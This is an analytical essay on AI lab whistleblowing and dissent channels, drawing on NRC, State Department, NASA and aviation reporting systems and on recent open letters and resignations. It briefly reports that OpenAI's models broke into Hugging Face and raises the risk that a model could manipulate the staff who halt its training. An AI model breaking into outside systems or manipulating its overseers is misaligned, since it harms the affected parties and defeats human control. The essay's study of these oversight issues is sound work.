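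The Information reports that one unnamed company responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic, however, publicly endorsed SB 53, which contains such protections. Even if the trade-secret argument is sound against such laws, it isn't a good reason to hide an internal policy, which mostly describes who receives a complaint and what happens next.

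Publishing a policy for raising concerns lets employees and outside experts look for gaps, as AIWI did with OpenAI's first version. A published policy can still be bad, and AIWI accepts that publication doesn't show whether managers follow the rules, whether investigators have enough time, or whether employees suffer informal retaliation.

Meta scores 4.7 on policy quality, but the Institute thinks the company undermines that score by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

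Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that employees wrote emails about poor monitoring of the company's newest models during testing. OpenAI encourages people to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions like these, so the report is some evidence of how it treats warnings, even if nobody used the Integrity Line. If the account is right, OpenAI's main problem was that nobody acted on the warnings, and another reporting channel would not fix that by itself.

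Google's ratings are another reason for caution. AIWI cites an evaluation of internal whistleblowing systems that placed Google in the bottom three of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, while the Future of Life Institute gives Google almost the same score as Anthropic. The two studies used different evidence and may have covered different parts of the company, but Google's high score depends heavily on the company's own description of a policy that outsiders can't read.

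### Is it safer to avoid internal channels?

The National Whistleblower Center generally advises employees to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's legal department. The Center warns, in a passage quoted by AIWI, that company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". They also have no duty to pass a complaint on to the government. An employee who tells them about a problem may therefore give the company time to prepare a defence without gaining any protection.

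OpenAI, by contrast, thinks safety concerns are often best discussed in the normal course of work, because judging them "can be a high context endeavor". An outside agency might need weeks to understand what a hacking test measures and which safeguards surround the model, whereas another evaluator at the lab could spot the engineer's mistake in an hour, or confirm the danger. Internal discussion also suits OpenAI because it keeps embarrassing disputes inside the company.

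Each side is right about a different kind of complaint. The Center's director, Stephen Kohn, whose law firm filed the SEC complaint about OpenAI's exit terms, handles cases in which an agency can investigate a suspected violation. That experience applies fairly well to version A but poorly to version C, where the company broke no rule and an agency may have nothing to enforce. Probably only people inside the lab can change that decision before the launch.

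The Center's advice rests partly on statistics about retaliation. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may therefore increase the risk of retaliation. The figure doesn't show this, because it leaves out how many people report internally. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up 90% of retaliation cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky.

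In an invented example, 10,000 people report concerns and 200 of them suffer retaliation. Of those 200, 180 had reported internally and 20 had gone only to an outside authority. The risk of each route depends on how many of the 10,000 used it:

| People who reported internally | Risk of retaliation after an internal report | Risk after an outside report only | Which was riskier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
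| 7,500 | 2.4% | 0.8% | Internal, by a factor of 3 |
| 9,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | Neither |
| 9,700 | 1.9% | 6.7% | Outside, by a factor of about 3.6 |

AIWI gives a figure that might fill the gap. According to the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first tried to raise the problem internally. Combined with the 90% figure, this would make internal reporting three times as risky, as in the first row. AIWI's 2025 article instead gives the internal share of retaliation cases documented by the SEC as 95%, which would make internal reporting about six times as risky.

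But award recipients are a poor sample of everyone who reports a concern, because they all went to the SEC. They don't include people whose company fixed the problem after an internal report, or people who gave up after being ignored. The true share of people who report internally is therefore probably higher than 75%, which would make the difference in risk smaller or even reverse it. Some people in the retaliation figures may also have reported internally first and suffered retaliation only after going to an authority.

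The Center could still be right about the risk. A company can't deliberately punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so a confidential report to an agency may well be safer than a signed complaint to a manager. An anonymous internal report would offer some of the same protection, at least in a team large enough to hide its author. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow similar employees who used different routes and compare how many on each route suffered retaliation.

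Internal reports may also do some good. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This makes it hard to argue that internal channels are generally useless, but it doesn't prove that the reports prevented trouble, because well-run companies may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws.

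After getting legal advice, which AIWI also recommends, an engineer facing version C would probably do best to raise the concern inside the lab first, where someone can still change the tests. In version A, the engineer can report both inside and outside the lab. OpenAI lets employees go to an outside authority without telling the company first, so an engineer there could report the skipped test to California's Attorney General and the Integrity Line on the same day.

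## How to design a channel for technical disagreement

In version C, the engineer and the lab disagree about whether the tests were good enough, and OpenAI doesn't try to settle that question when it reviews such concerns. A lab that wanted to settle it would need a different kind of channel, one with which several US government agencies have decades of experience.

*Stifling Dissent*, a report for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), reviews dissent channels at six agencies. It distinguishes reporting mechanisms, which only ensure that leaders hear a dissenting view, from resolution mechanisms, which investigate the issue and reach a conclusion. Agencies mostly use resolution mechanisms for technical disputes.

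### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Employees and contractors can use it to challenge a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out these steps:

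1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter informally, then files a form that describes the agency's position, their own view, the consequences of ignoring it and possible alternatives. An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file the form and pass messages.
2. The programme manager screens the form within 10 business days and may spend another 10 trying to broker an agreement.
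3. Within a further 10 business days, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the employee can supply. As far as possible, it excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position.
4. The panel and the employee agree on a short statement of the issues, which fixes the scope of the review.
5. The panel reads records, interviews people and reports within 75 business days.
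6. A senior official, usually the head of the office that produced the disputed document, decides within 30 business days and explains why in writing. The panel's report doesn't bind this official.
7. An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's executive director for operations. The target for deciding an appeal is 77 business days. Contractors can't appeal.

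The targets add up to 135 business days for a decision and about 45 weeks with an appeal. Afterwards the employee can ask the agency to publish the case file, and management decides what to release.

A separate non-concurrence process, which dates from 2006, lets employees who helped write or review a draft document decline to endorse it. They get at least one meeting and, on request, a written evaluation of their objection. They can't appeal the outcome, but they can file a Differing Professional Opinion once the agency issues the document. In one paper on reactor inspections, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff told the commissioners that the staff had considered an alternative view raised through a non-concurrence. The commissioners, who make the final decision, therefore learned of the dissent from the proposal itself.

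In a launch dispute, objecting to a draft decision is more useful than challenging a finished one. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator, but the NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62. NRC staff filed Differing Professional Opinions against the extensions. The recommended time for a review was 120 days, so even a review completed on schedule would have ended after the extension expired.

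The NRC publishes more about its dissent processes than other agencies do, and the results are mixed. From 2010 to 2018, staff filed about 15 non-concurrences and just over three Differing Professional Opinions a year. One employee's objection about reactor fuel failed at first, but an appeal led to several changes to agency processes in 2019. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach call changes like these "not uncommon", but they don't give the share of cases that changed a decision.

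In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. In a 2013 survey, three-quarters of respondents who had used the non-concurrence process said they had received a worse performance rating for doing so. With so few cases a year, these samples must have been small, and the surveys record what people believed had happened. One engineer, Raymond Gallucci, said that after he filed three opinions, he was left out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's expert. He also said the inspector general declined to investigate.

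The NRC changed its Differing Views Program in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports new targets of 11 to 21 business days for a Differing Professional Opinion and 11 to 15 for a non-concurrence, which had historically taken 59. A screening tool now ranks disputes by their importance for safety, and staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said reviews had been slow and many of the issues were "not all that safety significant".

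The changes are partly a response to an executive order and a 2024 law that pushed the agency to work faster. King expects no loss of thoroughness, but the evidence so far comes from two non-concurrence pilots, which averaged 7.5 business days. Cutting the other process from 135 days to 21 or fewer is a much bigger change, and a hard technical problem may need longer. In a 2018 survey cited by Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, most dissenters cared more about whether the processes worked than how long they took.

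### The State Department

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, because leaders weren't hearing objections and leaks were increasing. US citizens employed directly by the department can use it to send messages about foreign policy to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, who generally reply within 60 days. Senders cannot appeal, and the department doesn't publish how many messages it receives. After a lawsuit, it must release messages more than 25 years old.

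The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) promised "serious, high-level review and response", but several former diplomats told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that replies may only restate existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, was told informally, much later, that his memo had merit but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". But a 2013 message by the diplomat David Holmes led officials to reconsider how they divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan.

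Apart from a surge in the late 1970s, diplomats have used the State Department's Dissent Channel only about five to ten times a year. Department policy forbids retaliation, but investigators have confirmed cases of retaliation at least twice. In 1978 a board found that an ambassador had retaliated against a labour officer, Arthur Purcell, but imposed no penalty. In the 1990s the inspector general found that the ambassador to Ireland had punished two subordinates for using the channel. The Secretary of State reprimanded the ambassador, who kept the job.

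The channel still exists, and the State Department's current manual (2026) exempts dissent messages from the review required for employees' public statements. But a recent case shows its limits. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that ten officers received an award for a Dissent Channel cable opposing the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the government closed in 2025 anyway. According to one recipient quoted in the journal, the Secretary of State publicly denied that the cable existed.

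### NASA

In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers didn't obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven crew. NASA then created a formal process for dissenting opinions. Employees can challenge any decision they judge not to be in NASA's interests, even before it is final.

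At NASA, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. The document goes to the lowest manager with authority to decide. In an urgent case, the two sides can argue orally instead. A dissenter who loses can appeal repeatedly, up to the head of the agency, and appeals have gone that far at least twice. There are no fixed deadlines, and two cases that NASA's Nigel Packham helped run took between four and seven months.

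NASA usually puts a disputed decision on hold while the disagreement is being resolved. A manager may go ahead anyway, but has to acknowledge and accept responsibility for the risk that an appeal will later reverse the decision. This prevents a minor complaint from stopping a whole programme and gives the manager a personal reason to take major complaints seriously.

NASA separates technical authority from responsibility for cost and schedule, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended. Engineering, safety and health specialists have their own chain of command and can object to a programme manager's decision without depending on that manager for promotion. At a lab, the equivalent would be an evaluation team whose head doesn't report to anyone responsible for product launches.

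NASA's process is hard to evaluate because managers keep the records locally, and Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found no central count of cases or outcomes. NASA forbids retaliation, but its policy doesn't specify a penalty or a procedure for complaints.

### Aviation reporting and its limited immunity

The Aviation Safety Reporting System solves a different problem, which is getting people to admit mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for it, but NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the authorities about hazards and add reports to a public database. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year.

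A pilot who files a report within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or suspension for an accidental violation, although the FAA may still record the violation. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it doesn't apply to anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

The system would be useful for reporting mistakes, such as when an engineer discovers that they accidentally switched off a model's monitoring. It wouldn't help the evaluation engineer win an argument, because it has no panel, ruling or appeal. Several labs could send reports to one outside operator, which could spot a problem that each lab had seen only once. The labs would have to agree on what to share, and the reports would be harder to anonymize because only a few companies train frontier models.

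### The military route

Federal law forbids anyone to stop a member of the armed forces from lawfully communicating with Congress or an inspector general. It also forbids reprisals for these "protected communications", and for reports to the chain of command about lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A service member who suffers a reprisal normally has a year to complain to an inspector general, who investigates and makes recommendations. The service member can then ask a board to correct their service record.

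This protects the person who speaks up but doesn't settle the disagreement. Michael Horowitz, who chaired the council of federal inspectors general, said in 2018 that inspectors general "are not to settle policy disputes". Two members of Congress proposed a confidential dissent channel for the Defense Department in 2019, but the proposal failed.

The route also depends on the inspectors' independence. President Trump fired at least 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including those at the Defense and State Departments, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*. A lab's compliance office is in a similar position if the chief executive can dismiss its head without asking the board.

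| System | Who can file | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRC, Differing Professional Opinion | Employees and contractors | A senior official, after a panel's report | Target of 11 to 21 business days | Employees only | The case file, if the dissenter asks and management agrees |
| NRC, non-concurrence | Employees who worked on the document | A senior manager | Target of 11 to 15 business days | Only on eligibility | The case record, on the same conditions |
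| State Department | US citizens employed directly | Nobody has to resolve the issue | Reply generally within 60 days | None | Messages over 25 years old |
| NASA dissenting opinions | Direct employees | The lowest manager with authority | None | Up to the head of NASA | No central record |
| Aviation reporting | Aviation workers | Nobody | 10 days to qualify for immunity | None | Reports without names |
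| Military protected communications | Service members | An inspector general investigates reprisals | Normally a year to complain | A records-correction board | Summary statistics |

### Who should judge the dispute

A manager already knows the project and can settle a dispute quickly. But in a launch dispute, the manager may have set the schedule and would then be judging their own decision. An independent panel avoids this and gives the engineer a reason to think the outcome wasn't decided in advance.

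Panels take experts' time, and a lab may have few people who understand both the model and the tests but didn't work on the launch. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests drawing the panel from an internal audit team. The proposal is for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas, but a company could do the same. Auditors would be more independent than product engineers, but they would need enough technical knowledge to notice a bad test, which ordinary auditors probably lack.

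The panel's findings should probably not bind executives, who remain responsible for the launch. The Department of Energy has a sensible intermediate rule, under which an official who wants to depart from a panel's recommendations needs approval from someone more senior. At a lab, that person could be the chief executive, and the board could receive a copy of the reasons.

### A written reply and an appeal to the board

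A written reply with reasons would ease the sense of futility that keeps people silent. It also makes managers say what they believe, so that someone can check it later. But lawyers may strip out anything that could embarrass the company in court. A State Department employee who received such a reply in 1975 called it "mealy-mouthed". Agreeing on the issues beforehand makes evasion harder, because the reader can see which ones the reply doesn't answer.

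An appeal to the board protects the engineer from an executive determined to launch. The NRC's reactor fuel case shows that a second review can produce changes after the first has rejected an objection. But directors may know less about the tests than the panel, and a board that heard every complaint would end up managing launches. A lab could limit appeals to severe risks and to errors in the panel's report or the executive's reply. The board would need its own technical adviser, because otherwise it would mostly hear management's account.

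### Pausing a launch or a training run

If a lab launches a model while employees are still disputing its safety, an objection may be upheld too late to prevent harm. The lab can withdraw the model from its own servers, but it can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out or recall weights that people have downloaded. But automatically pausing a launch whenever someone objects would give each employee a temporary veto, which a saboteur or someone with a grudge could use.

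Quickly screening complaints reduces the cost of pausing launches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each pause costs a lab $10 million and one dispute in 50 reveals a serious flaw. Pausing for every dispute would cost $500 million for each flaw found. If a one-day screen let 40 of the 50 launches proceed but kept the justified complaint, the cost would fall to $100 million. That would be worth paying if the flaw had more than a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the financial threshold in SB 53. But a screen might also reject the justified complaint, so the lab should pause the launch when in doubt.

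A dangerous training run may leave no time even for a screen. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run immediately, much as a Toyota worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord. A designated senior person would carry out the instruction and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it learned to manipulate them. The employee might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within an hour, and a credible threat would reach the board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

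Such a rule could have mattered in the incident Robinson described at OpenAI, where a training run continued after an alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the risk of sabotage and offers a weaker version, in which staff request a pause and a risk team quickly reviews the request. The stronger version seems tolerable for a company if the first halt lasts only an hour. Repeated halts by the same person would need a different rule.

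### Contractors and outside evaluators

Labs rely on outside testers, who may see a problem that employees have missed. The NRC and the Department of Energy both let contractors file dissents. The NRC will also add money to a contract to cover the time a contractor spends preparing one, which removes an obstacle that a lab could easily overlook.

Opening the channel to outsiders carries risks. A testing company that says more testing is needed may want to sell it, and giving outsiders access to the case file could expose secrets. A lab could handle both problems by admitting only people who worked on the model and showing them only the evidence they need. The NRC's refusal to let contractors appeal is harder to defend, because the Department of Energy does allow it and a contractor's evidence is no weaker than an employee's. But letting contractors appeal isn't enough, because the Department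 of Energy's contractors have a long history of retaliating against their own staff.

### A procedure for a launch decision

The following procedure combines non-concurrence with NASA's hold and the NRC's panel. Before launch, each evaluator would record whether the testing was adequate. An evaluator who judged it inadequate could file a dispute, which a coordinator outside the launch team would handle.

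| Business day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The engineer files two pages giving the disputed decision, the evidence, the possible harm and the change requested, and may nominate a panel member. |
| 1 | The coordinator checks that the concern is about safety and is new. If the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, the launch can't proceed until the dispute ends. |
| 2 | The coordinator appoints three panel members, one of them from the engineer's list. The panel, the engineer and the launch manager agree on the issues. |
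| 3–5 | The panel examines the results, hears both sides and may order a short extra test. Its members do no other work. |
| 6 | The panel gives its report to the engineer and the executive responsible for the launch. |
| 7 | The executive answers each issue in writing. Rejecting the panel's advice requires the chief executive's approval and notice to the board. |
| 8 | The engineer may appeal to a board committee. |
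| 10 | The committee allows the launch, sets conditions or delays it. The hold ends unless the committee extends it. |

Suppose the engineer files on a Monday and the launch is planned for Wednesday of the following week. That Wednesday is business day 7, so the executive would reply on the launch date. The launch would be delayed only if there were an appeal, and then by up to three business days unless the committee extended the hold. An engineer who filed the day before a launch could delay it by about two weeks, which gives managers a reason to ask evaluators for their views early.

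The procedure's success would depend largely on which issues the panel considered. The panel could find out whether the model's hacking scores were still rising when testing stopped, and whether longer tests would probably change the result. It could also check whether the summary for senior leaders included this. It couldn't determine how much risk the company should accept, which is a judgement for executives and the board. If the scores were still rising, the company could reasonably release the model without its most capable hacking functions while testing continued.

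The timetable is tight. The NRC's two pilots suggest that an agency can finish some reviews in about this time, but they don't show that a panel could review a difficult question about a frontier model as quickly. If the panel can't finish in time, it should say what it still needs to know and how long that would take, and the executive will have to decide whether to wait.

The engineer would also need protection after filing. The NRC tells managers to keep dissenters in relevant discussions and not to rate them lower for using the process, yet its surveys found widespread complaints. A lab could let a colleague file on the engineer's behalf, as the NRC does and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, though in a small team the content may reveal who raised the concern. The lab could also write its promise not to retaliate into employment contracts. No law protects version C as such, but a court might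 enforce a contractual promise.

### Dissent that changes nothing

A company can use a dissent channel to contain criticism. Employees feel they have done their duty, managers can point to a fair procedure, and the launch goes ahead as planned. Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat, wrote that the State Department's channel was best pictured as "a shredder".

Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, found that NRC interviewees widely agreed the agency's dissent processes would be worth keeping even if they never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to express their views. That may be true for an agency that publishes the dissent, since outsiders can learn from it. In a secretive lab, employees would mostly learn not to bother using a channel that never changed anything.

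A channel can be working even if it rarely changes decisions, because most disputed decisions may have been right. Smaller effects also matter, such as an extra test or a correction to a safety report. Each reply could list the actions the company has agreed to, with a person responsible and a date for each. Any dissent that remains should go into the document the final decision-maker signs. Harrison also notes that the US drug regulator's survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible to staff. A lab could do this internally without publishing anything secret.

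### Too many disputes, or the wrong kind

The agencies' records suggest that overload is not the main danger. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and gets about ten formal disputes or fewer. Its problem was that each one took months. A panel of three working for five days uses 15 days of expert time, so ten disputes a year would take 150 days, less than one full-time employee works in a year. A lab could still get a rush of complaints after a controversial decision. Allowing joint complaints would help. In 2017, more than 1,000 State Department employees signed a single dissent message.

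Strict entry rules may cause more trouble than they prevent. At the drug regulator's centre for evaluating medicines, a panel reviews a dispute only if it involves a significant negative effect on public health. The centre received two submissions in nine years and rejected both. Harrison's interviewees preferred to keep entry to the NRC's processes open and spend less effort on minor issues. A lab could do the same by having one expert answer small disagreements in writing within three days and keeping the panel for severe risks.

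Ordinary office disputes need a separate channel. The NRC excludes pay, personnel grievances and misconduct from its process. USAID's Direct Channel was broader, and a complaint about the agency's lack of Hispanic staff led USAID to change a degree requirement that had removed a disproportionate share of minority applicants. These complaints can be worth hearing, but a panel of AI evaluators is the wrong group to hear them. The Foreign Service Journal describes a State Department employee who objected that the Dissent Channel accepts only policy concerns and that staff have no good way to challenge how the department treats people.

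Many complaints will combine a technical disagreement with an allegation about a person. An engineer may believe that the tests were weak and that the manager is a bully who wants a promotion. The coordinator should send the allegation about the manager to HR and let the panel examine the tests. The NRC tells its panels to disregard the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives, and a lab should do the same.

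## Taking a concern outside the company

An employee who has raised a concern inside the lab without result, or doesn't trust the lab enough to try, can go to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist, sign a joint letter, or resign publicly. The table lists these routes roughly by how many people learn who the employee is. Legal protection depends on who receives the concern, and no federal law gives employees of private AI companies a general right to go to the press.

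| Route | Who learns the employee's name | What it suits | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | Agency staff, or only a lawyer if the report is anonymous | A suspected breach of law, with evidence | A long wait, often without news |
| Legislator | A legislator's office, and everyone if there is a hearing | A danger that current law misses | Involvement in a political fight |
| Journalist, in confidence | One or a few journalists | Specific facts the public can understand | Possible breach of contract, and a hunt for the source |
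| Joint letter | Everyone, unless the employee signs anonymously | A general demand that many colleagues share | Loss of detail |
| Public resignation | Everyone | Disagreement with the company's whole direction | The job, unvested equity and access to information |

### Regulators

A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, so it suits version A of the engineer's case, where the lab skipped a test the law required. The SEC's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023 (Beri and Baker, 2026, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*).

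Most people who report to the SEC see no result. In the 2024 fiscal year, the agency received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Those figures don't give a success rate, because awards often concern older tips and many tips contain nothing useful. By one estimate that Beri and Baker cite, only 30 to 50 people screen the tips, which means about 500 or more each per year. An engineer who reports a skipped test can help them check the claim quickly by naming the test and saying where the records are.

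Regulators have achieved little so far on frontier AI safety. The SEC has taken no public action on the complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements. The clearest results come from other parts of the technology industry. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, and AIWI says his reports to American regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. But the US road-safety agency had been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software since 2021, so Krupski was at most one source among several. Tesla put him under surveillance and sanctioned him. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but he remains unemployed.

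Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features, and Jones appears to have kept his job.

### Legislators

Legislators can help with version C, where the launch is dangerous but lawful, because they can change the law. They can also question executives in public. They usually can't stop a launch planned for next week, and they may use an employee's evidence for political purposes the employee doesn't share.

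The best-known example is Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents showing that Facebook knew its products caused harm. She may have strengthened the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, but AIWI probably gives her too much credit when it says her testimony directly shaped them. The European Commission had proposed the first law in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft of the second in May 2021, months before Haugen went public. AIWI is more careful about Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit agreement, and says the direct link between his case and later laws such as California's SB 53 is unknown.

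State legislators may be the most receptive outside audience for AI lab employees' concerns. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together to slow frontier AI development. These lawmakers would also be best placed to fix a gap in those laws if an employee brought them evidence of one.

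### Journalists

All 16 anonymous cases in AIWI's collection reached the public through journalists. In April 2025, OpenAI insiders said the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. Their complaint is very close to the evaluation engineer's. AIWI mentions no resulting change at OpenAI in its account.

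A leak from Meta four months later had more effect. It exposed a 200-page internal document, approved by Meta's legal team and chief ethicist, that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. Afterwards 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. Two cases can't show why some leaks have more effect than others, but the Meta story was based on a document and needed no technical explanation, whereas few readers can judge how long a hacking test should take.

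Four of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity and had it at first, but two later lost it. Those two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, had leaked government secrets, so they faced investigators with far more power than a company's security team. But a lab can still narrow down the suspects by checking who had access to a document, as OpenAI reportedly does.

OpenAI accounts for six of AIWI's 16 cases and xAI for five. These companies may have more problems than their rivals, or they may have more employees who talk to the press and more reporters covering them.

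### The Right to Warn letter

A joint letter shows that more than one person shares a concern and makes it harder for a company to single anyone out. Employees of competing companies can also use one to show each other where they stand. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees did this in 2026, when they signed an open letter urging limits on military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their complaint that officials were dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in". OpenAI still made a deal with the Pentagon afterward.

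The Right to Warn letter of 4 June 2024 dealt with the freedom to speak at all. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes the signatories as 13 former OpenAI employees, but this is wrong. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

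| Request | What became of it |
| --- | --- |
| Don't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by blocking vested financial benefits | Largely met at OpenAI, which released most former staff from their agreements but never said whether it would exclude critics from share sales. SB 53 limits such contracts for some employees. |
| Give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met. OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous channels, and SB 53 requires large developers to have one for covered employees. Neither company's published policy appears to include an independent expert body. |
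| Support open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Mixed. Anthropic staff have publicly agreed with a departing critic, but three researchers say OpenAI dismissed them for being outspoken. |
| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | Mostly unmet. OpenAI lists leaking to the media as misconduct. Google says it protects responsible disclosure to the media as a last resort, but outsiders can't read its policy. |

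OpenAI had opened its anonymous hotline and started releasing former employees before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused all of these changes. It probably helped keep attention on the subject until legislators took it up, but nobody has shown that the laws would have been different without it.

Platformer criticised the signatories for saying little about specific products or decisions. They were vague partly because the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about stopped them from saying more. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in *The New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. This was the only claim an outsider could check. Microsoft at first denied it, but checking led the company to acknowledge that a small test had used an early version of the model.

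### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Employees of competing labs published a much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories feared that AI systems doing AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them, and that no company or country would slow down alone.

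Reports give different numbers of signatures because people kept signing. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures. Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. An early count on thezvi's blog compares signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who had signed | Signatures | Employees (rounded) |
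| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares don't measure how many employees are worried. The totals include sales and office staff, some people may not have seen the letter in time, and someone who wanted an immediate halt might have refused to sign because the letter was too mild.

The letter is weak evidence of dissent, because management largely agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous. It is striking that so many hid their names on a letter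 their own executives had signed, though they may have feared publicity more than their employer.

The letter won broad support by making a modest request. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that it asks no company to slow down now, and quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network saying that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". The Decoder adds that the signatories don't agree with one another. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter played down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

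The federal government had not granted the request by mid-September. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China wouldn't stop. The letter's signatories had asked only for the ability to slow down later, a weaker demand than the pause he rejected.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the day Bessent spoke. By 13 September, Coxon's first post on X had 169 million views, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 reached 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million.

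Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety. A *Wall Street Journal* story republished by To Vima says he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and still thought its efforts were earnest. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms humans across a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected the race to force it to cut corners. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he revealed no secrets. His resignation was therefore a public form of version C, since he alleged no breach and leaked no evidence.

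Reports conflict on how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says three years "at the lab", but the article says three years at Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Coxon told Axios four months. paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most, and mentions critics who say six weeks. Coxon's own figure seems the most reliable, but by that figure or the shorter ones, he was new to Anthropic and knew OpenAI much better.

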